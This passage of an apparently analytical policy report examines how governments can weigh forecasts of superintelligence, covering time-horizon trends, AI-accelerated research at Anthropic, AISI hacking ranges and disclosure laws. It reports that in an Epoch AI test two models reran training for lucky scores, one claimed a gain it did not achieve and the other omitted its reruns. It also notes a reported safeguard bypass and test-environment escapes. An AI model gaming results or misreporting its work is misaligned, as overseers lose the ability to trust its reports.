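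Economic growth gives officials another reason to doubt the danger. Data centers bring construction work and investment now, while nobody sees the benefits of a disaster prevented. Elections add to the pressure because members of the House serve two-year terms. A member who voted for strict rules in 2026 could lose the industry's support at once, and might leave Congress before anyone knew whether the rules had been necessary. Uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive also gave British ministers an excuse for delaying the law they had promised.

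Campaign money is harder to interpret. Federal filings show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political committee supporting Trump. But Musk, who backed Amodei's call to slow down, spent more than $250 million helping Trump win in 2024. If donors simply bought Trump's opinion about AI, he should have found at least some merit in that call. A better explanation may be that he and his donors already agreed about regulation in general.

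When Trump attacked Amodei in September, his administration was also in court with Anthropic over a dispute about military safeguards. Nolan reports that in February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge called the government's actions retaliation, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label.

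Venture capital investors like Sacks make money when startups can challenge the leading companies, so he had reason to dislike rules that only large companies could afford. But anyone could check his observation that the leading models had similar scores in August 2025, so his background doesn't weaken it.

Officials who warn about AI have interests of their own. AISI's budget and influence grow when ministers worry about AI, and so do MI5's. Ursula von der Leyen used a near-term forecast to argue for the flexible budget she wanted. Senator Sanders has campaigned against billionaires for decades, and a ban on superintelligence would restrict several of them.

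Statements that go against the speaker's interest are the most informative. A "hoax" post from Trump is very weak evidence about the danger, because he would probably have written it whether or not the danger was real. Bessent's warning to the banks about Claude Mythos is stronger evidence, since he wanted fast growth and a lead over China and had no obvious reason to alarm Wall Street. For the same reason, an admission by Amodei that progress had stalled would be much stronger evidence than his next forecast of rapid progress.

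A person's motive for making a statement can weaken it as evidence, but doesn't show that it is false. An official who decides that Amodei would predict superintelligence whatever the evidence should ignore the prediction and return to the 20% belief in the example, not drop to zero. Whether that 20% was right depends on evidence that Amodei's financial interests can't affect, such as how much of the research is already done by AI.

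## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The shortest forecasts depend on AI soon doing much of the work of building better AI, because human researchers alone would probably take longer. Sarma and colleagues say that how much AI speeds up AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier as its view of how much AI speeds up AI research has changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to help less with research in the meantime. In November 2026, the group moved its dates earlier, mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was helping one company.

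### A simple model of the feedback

Let A be AI's ability, and suppose its percentage growth rate is proportional to A to the power k:

growth rate of A = r × A^k

The constant r sets the starting speed. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before, so small differences in k lead to very different outcomes. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, which is an invented figure.

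| k | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0 | The same | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 10 years |

With k at 0.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under four years here. Doubling can't continue forever, because chips and electricity run out, but progress would become extremely fast before something stopped it. With k at −0.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI may still be helping its developers. An official can therefore consistently accept that AI speeds up AI research and doubt that a takeoff will follow.

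Better AI raises k because it gets more research done. But the easiest discoveries come first, and testing the harder ones takes more computing power, which lowers k. If each doubling of ability speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next doubling, k is positive.

Nobody can measure k directly, because there is no agreed unit of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. The value of k for the same model can therefore depend on the measure used. For example, a model's test score might rise over three years from 100 to 110, 120 and 130, while the length of task it can complete rises from one hour to two, four and eight. Measured by the score, k is negative, because yearly growth falls from 10% to about 8%, but measured by task length, which doubles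 every year, k is zero.

Companies have also been adding staff and computers, which speed up progress whether or not AI is helping. k may also change over time. In a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once put the overall speed-up from AI at less than 50%, and expected a dramatic acceleration only around the time AI could do all the research. If he was right, measurements of k taken before that point would be of little use for predicting what happens afterward.

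### How long a task AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known time horizon, which uses a success rate of 50%. An AI with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the AI may need only minutes.

The first five figures below come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), and the last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

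| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A positive k would shorten the doubling time, but so would heavier spending on training.

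METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings. The trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

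Doubling a time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the leap from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive, but not the progress since, because recent models have kept doubling their time horizons in the harder range.

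A stronger objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published data on how AI performs on their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the trend implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, making the internal figure about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is still 33-fold.

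The gap depends partly on the choice of 80%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they could do much longer tasks if the required success rate were near 50%. Some real assignments are also impossible or hopelessly vague. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, employers care about real assignments, and on those AI was far less dependable than METR's chart suggests. Udinmwen also reports that the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

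Nobody knows how long a time horizon would have to be to show that AI could replace a company's programmers. In August Lifland and colleagues called this a huge weakness of their own forecasting method, since perhaps no finite task length would be enough.

### Tests of original research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested AI models on the whole process of discovery. It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch judged their results against a recent method developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

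Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

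Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of its results, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to come up with.

The test was demanding because Owen and Bye compared the models with a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method also fail. Nobody gave human researchers the same chips and deadline, and the test covered only one invention. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 couldn't reliably do what a strong research team does, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher.

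Kirgis and colleagues had tried a different design in July, summarized in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. But because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorized the answers.

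METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on a year earlier, when models were "clearly below" it.

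The strongest public models still have this weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. According to FutureSearch, Google reports in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

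### The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

AI can speed up a company's research even if it can't do research alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this speedup. METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing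 power did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the answer varies considerably with the method. The last column below applies METR's 80% to each version of the estimate.

| Version of the estimate | Pace compared with the past | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
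| Lowest | 1.1 times | 1.08 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times | 1.32 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 1.72 times |
| Highest | 2.9 times | 2.52 times |

An AI contribution of 1.08 would hardly matter. Lifland and colleagues used a figure of 1.7 when they shortened their forecasts, and calculated that it put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR offered two explanations for why the number is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

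For AI to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, it would have to speed up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using the example of a doubling. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence.

1. A model's ability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double its pace.
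2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the output of new methods is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary speed-up is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. But people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and earlier estimates varied widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found coders worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. That is probably an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April, the average reported speed-up was four times.

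AI could make researchers ten times as fast and still achieve only 15% of a human invention's gain. If AI instantly did 90% of a researcher's work, and the researcher did the rest at the old speed, the whole job would take a tenth of the time. The remaining 10% could consist of choosing what to try and judging whether it worked, which models did badly in the Epoch and Kirgis tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. It reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks of a few days, while people still set its priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

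In that situation even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise the speed-up above 10 until it took over some of the last 10%. Meanwhile, discoveries would keep getting harder, so k would turn negative. If AI took over half of what remained, the speed-up would jump to 20. Tracking the tasks themselves is one way to see which is happening. Epoch AI has divided a frontier company's research into more than 60 tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

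METR's estimate therefore matters a great deal for the forecasts, but it doesn't settle them, because it gives the size of the speed-up in one year and a takeoff requires the speed-up to keep growing. In the simple model, a one-time doubling of the pace could be a higher r with k still at zero. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it tested before release, could fully automate AI research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with 80%, so officials have to take the most important number largely on trust.

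### Mathematical proofs and open-ended research

AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics during the same period in which it failed to invent a training method. In November 2026, two months after it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two matrices, or n-by-n grids of numbers, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. The proof shows that about n^2.25 steps are enough, so doubling n multiplies the work by less than five, and that no method can do better. Andreas Maier wrote in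 *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers had since re-proved the faster method and that OpenAI had formalized the exponent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

AI is probably not directly speeding itself up with this method, at least for now, even though AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Earlier methods with very low exponents saved time only on matrices far larger than any that computers handle in practice, and the same may be true of this one.

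The proofs matter more as evidence of what AI can do. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorize, so AI can do more than repeat its training data. It can find deep new ideas when it has a clear goal and can check its attempts with little effort.

Much of AI research doesn't offer those conditions. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, but someone at an AI company has to decide which of many possible experiments to run on scarce computers. Each experiment may take weeks and still give an ambiguous result. Sol and Fable 5 got better scores by rerunning the same training until they were lucky. That wouldn't work with a proof checker, which rejects a wrong proof every time. Companies also train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can recognize it.

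Some AI research does resemble mathematics, though, in having exact, measurable goals, such as making a given training program run faster. In January 2026 an AI method produced code for one chip program that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the easily checked programming tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided they needed few new ideas. For AI to complete 90% of such tasks, it predicted, they would have to be ones that take a person only hours or days.

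The mathematical results therefore carry over to AI research to the extent that companies can turn that research into problems with easy, exact checks. If they can do this for most of the work, the proofs are evidence that AI could soon surpass human researchers. Choosing a research direction may take the longest to convert.

Inconsistency also limits how long AI can work unsupervised. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on one try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

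Small error rates add up over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, completes 20 steps without error only 54% of the time. Real agents do better because they test and correct their work, as their week-long programming tasks show. The exam also overstates how often they err in ordinary use, since its writers started from questions that some model had already got wrong. But agents can correct only the mistakes they detect, and a badly chosen experiment may be harder to detect than a program that crashes.

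### Which technical obstacles remain

Skeptics in Washington, including Sacks and Donovan, gave technical reasons in 2025 for doubting the forecasts. Kannegieter (2024) had already published a longer list in August 2024 in *AI Timelines and National Security*, which argued against predictions of AGI by 2027.

| Obstacle | Raised by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models are bad at mathematics | Donovan, Kannegieter | Gone |
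| Models can't reason about anything new | Kannegieter | Gone in mathematics, weaker elsewhere |
| Good training data will run out | Kannegieter | Hasn't stopped progress |
| Models make things up | Kannegieter | Still there |
| People must guide and check every step | Sacks | Guidance much less necessary, checking still necessary |
| Models don't set their own goals | Sacks | Still largely true of research priorities |

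Mathematics has changed the most. Kannegieter noted that GPT-4 never got more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits, and took this as a sign that models hadn't learned the underlying rules. That was a fair description of GPT-4. But Kannegieter also claimed that language models in general "can't reason", which the proofs of 2026 have refuted.

The argument about data was partly right. Kannegieter cited a median estimate that high-quality public text would run out by 2028, a date that hasn't arrived. Companies have meanwhile found another way to train models, which can attempt millions of mathematical and programming problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. That doesn't help much with expertise that nobody has recorded, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which idea will work. Kannegieter considered unrecorded expertise especially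 important for AI research.

Fabrication has been harder to fix. Kannegieter warned that an AI system doing research would soon be useless if it invented even a small share of its findings and then built on them. Two years later, Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents reported. Fabrication is less serious when a computer can check the results, but a person still has to check open-ended research, and the time this takes limits how much AI can speed up the work.

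Officials who relied on this whole list in 2025 would have expected much slower progress than occurred. The remaining list is narrower, but it concerns the judgment and honesty that AI would need to run a research program by itself. Progress in these areas is also hard to track. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks without a clear test of success. Officials may therefore not get a chart of AI's research judgment as simple as the one for task length.

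## Whether governments can check the companies' claims

Executives who forecast superintelligence by 2028 have seen their companies' best models, internal measurements of research speed, and plans for future training. Most officials haven't seen this evidence. They may still be right to doubt the forecasts, but they have much less information on which to base that judgment.

### What only the companies can see

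In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests. Mills adds that these models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so they were not superintelligent.

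Anonymous employees may exaggerate, but outsiders can check part of this account. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. A mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so the proof establishes a minimum for what the model can do, at least in mathematics, but not how much more it can do.

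How much the secrecy matters depends on whether the gap between internal and public models stays the same. Suppose public models are always six months behind internal ones (an invented figure). If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the internal models can handle tasks about three times as long. But an official who follows the public trend is only six months out of date, a small error in a forecast for 2030.

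The error would grow if companies released less. Mills reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did so, public models would level off while internal ones kept improving, and officials who saw only the public models could not tell this from a real plateau.

Research speed is harder to observe than model strength because there is no product to test. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of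 the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a minister who read only that statement might have assumed a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

Governments can see part of a company's training plans. Data centers need land, chips and electricity, all of which leave records, and Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its large commitments to buy computing power. Officials can use this information to estimate roughly how much computing power a company will have in 2028, but not how much of it will go into one model, when that training will start or what methods the company will use. Amodei voluntarily disclosed one such date in November, when he said Anthropic's next pretraining run would start in January.

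### How government testers get access

Governments see unreleased models mostly because companies let them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both rely on voluntary agreements. The law firm DWT (2026) says CAISI's agreements cover tests before release, focusing on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such reviews in May, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

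These tests look for dangers that a model could pose within months. They are therefore useful to officials who disagree about superintelligence, but they aren't designed to predict when it will arrive. An agreement to test models before release may also miss any that a company never intends to release.

AISI's hacking tests show how much a government can establish for itself. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models try to attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, though it averaged 22 steps across its attempts.

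AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest range, Zero Energy. It has stronger defenses, and a model can get in only by finding a weakness its designers didn't plan.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
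|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's median cost was $168.

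GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row on this range. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about one time in 20, so Astra's true rate is probably higher.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The missing safeguards matter to a hospital that wants to know what a criminal could do with the public version, but they matter less for a forecast of what a model can do without restrictions. The setup error is a problem for both purposes, although GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

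AISI could also use the result to check OpenAI's statement, made before Astra's release, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its test supported that rating for both Astra models, so British officials didn't have to rely on OpenAI's statement alone. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

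### What a test can say about a date

An official who wants to predict the date of superintelligence from test results needs comparable scores over time, a reason to think the trend will continue, and a score that would amount to superintelligence. AISI's ranges provide little of this. The Last Ones and Zero Energy are different tests, so the improvement between April and December can't be converted into a rate and extended to 2028. Two models have already succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so it can't show how much better the next one is. And no hacking score would amount to superintelligence, because a model could excel at hacking and still be poor at biology.

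AISI has been careful about such predictions. In 2025 it found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the leading models at hacking, and a later study found a smaller gap. But AISI warned against using the later result to predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

Tests are better at showing that a forecast is going wrong than at confirming it. If powerful AI is coming by mid-2028, as Amodei's June forecast implies, new models should keep beating the harder ranges that AISI builds. If several generations of models failed the same range throughout 2027, officials would have a reason to doubt his forecast that didn't depend on his motives. Success would be weaker evidence for the forecast, since AI could become excellent at hacking without becoming excellent at everything.

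### What METR could and couldn't verify

Anthropic has given METR, an outside reviewer, more than a model to test. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

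The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and whether the public version of its internal report gave a fair picture. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They couldn't check whether the internal report was accurate or complete. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

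METR's access improved that autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. It also provided them with desks and company computers and gave up any veto over the risk analysis they published, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

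Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and told METR it redacted heavily to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also make it hard for others to challenge METR's conclusion. Publishing everything might still not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

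Outside reviewers can still catch a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about the overall risk.

Reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles within that time. Such a late warning may still be useful, but officials should read it as describing the models Anthropic had in July.

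### The two American orders of June 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version of the order on reviewing new models that he had declined to sign in May. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the review voluntary. It tells agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on the review authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

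This arrangement may give a few officials with security clearance better information about hacking, but it has little to do with timelines. It doesn't require tests of research ability. Developers can ask whether a model still under development would be covered, but the 30 days of access depend on a planned release. If a company kept its best model for its own researchers, the 30 days would never begin.

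Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The restriction applied "to any destination worldwide", according to the letter quoted by News Times (2026), and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it cut off all users of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

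The second order didn't formally contradict the first, because Trump's order had ruled out compulsory licensing only under its own section on frontier models, and Lutnick acted under export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long treated remote use of software as outside those controls, including in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a foreigner's question "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights or code.

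The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the company's models could do. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would exploit them, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says that another American company had alerted the government to a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a general way to unlock its hacking abilities.

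An outsider had no good way to judge who was right. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether his department had tested every company's models against the same standard. AISI answered similar questions about Zero Energy by publishing the number of runs, the older model's failures and the test's limits. Some details of a hacking technique have to stay secret, but a government can usually say who tested a model and what they compared it with.

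On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, but it came two weeks after its main competitor had lost every customer for its two newest models. Lutnick soon lifted the restrictions entirely but kept the option of reimposing them. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity.

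Neither order depended on a belief that superintelligence was near. Trump's doesn't mention superintelligence, and Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order* that it followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit security flaws at scale. Lutnick was worried about foreign spies using existing models. He generally wanted the federal government to leave AI companies alone, yet he imposed the most drastic restriction of the year.

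### What the state laws make companies disclose

Three states have gone further than the federal government by requiring some disclosures. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
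| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes, so the fine alone won't persuade a company to reveal something valuable, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

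None of these requirements makes a company disclose when it expects superintelligence, how fast its research is going or what it plans to train next. A safety framework describes what the company would do if a model became dangerous, and the same framework could be sensible whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. Incident reports are somewhat more informative, because more frequent escapes from test environments may mean that models are getting more capable, though they may also mean that developers are getting careless.

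SB 53 comes closest to providing the missing evidence. It also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could cover models that are never released, but they address risk rather than when superintelligence might arrive, and the companies do the assessments themselves. The law's whistleblower protections are similarly limited, because they cover certain employees who report a serious danger to the public and might not cover one who knew only that research had become three times as fast.

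The Illinois audits could help officials trust what companies publish about safety, but they don't start until 2028. The period covered by Amodei's June forecast runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

### Disclosures that would test a forecast

To make a forecast testable, a company would have to define what it expects, give probabilities by date, and then report on the things that should change along the way. The table's example is a company that has forecast superintelligence by the end of 2028.

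| What the company discloses | What would support the forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Its best internal model's scores on tests that a government body keeps secret | Steady gains across many subjects, including open-ended research | Large gains only in mathematics and programming |
| How much AI speeds up its research, measured the same way each quarter | A speed-up that keeps growing | A speed-up that levels off as AI use increases |
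| Which research tasks still need people | AI takes over choosing experiments and judging results | People still do both in 2028 |
| Start dates and computing power for the next training runs | Runs begin on time and at the planned size | Repeated delays, or smaller runs |

The first disclosure has to cover unreleased models, or a company could change the apparent trend just by changing which models it releases. Government staff should also run the tests themselves, because companies could otherwise report only their best attempt, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Epoch AI's experiment.

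An experiment would measure AI's effect on research speed better than asking employees how much faster they feel. A company could take 40 small research projects each quarter and toss a coin to decide which teams worked without AI. If the teams with AI took five days on average and the others took ten, AI would have doubled the speed on projects of that kind. Because a company can assign its own staff, it would avoid the problem METR had with volunteers. The experiment would take up some working time, and small projects might not represent large ones, but officials could compare the results from one quarter to the next.

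Companies have good reasons not to publish all of this, because rivals and hostile governments could learn from their training plans. Companies could instead give the full figures to AISI or CAISI in confidence and publish only a summary that the agency had checked. A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast, which is a short code calculated from the document. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the forecast, but when the company released the document a year later, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the forecast to fit events.

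If quarterly figures started in January 2027, officials would have six sets before the middle of 2028. That is too few to prove a long-term trend, but enough to notice if the speed-up has stopped growing.

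## What a wrong judgment would cost in each direction

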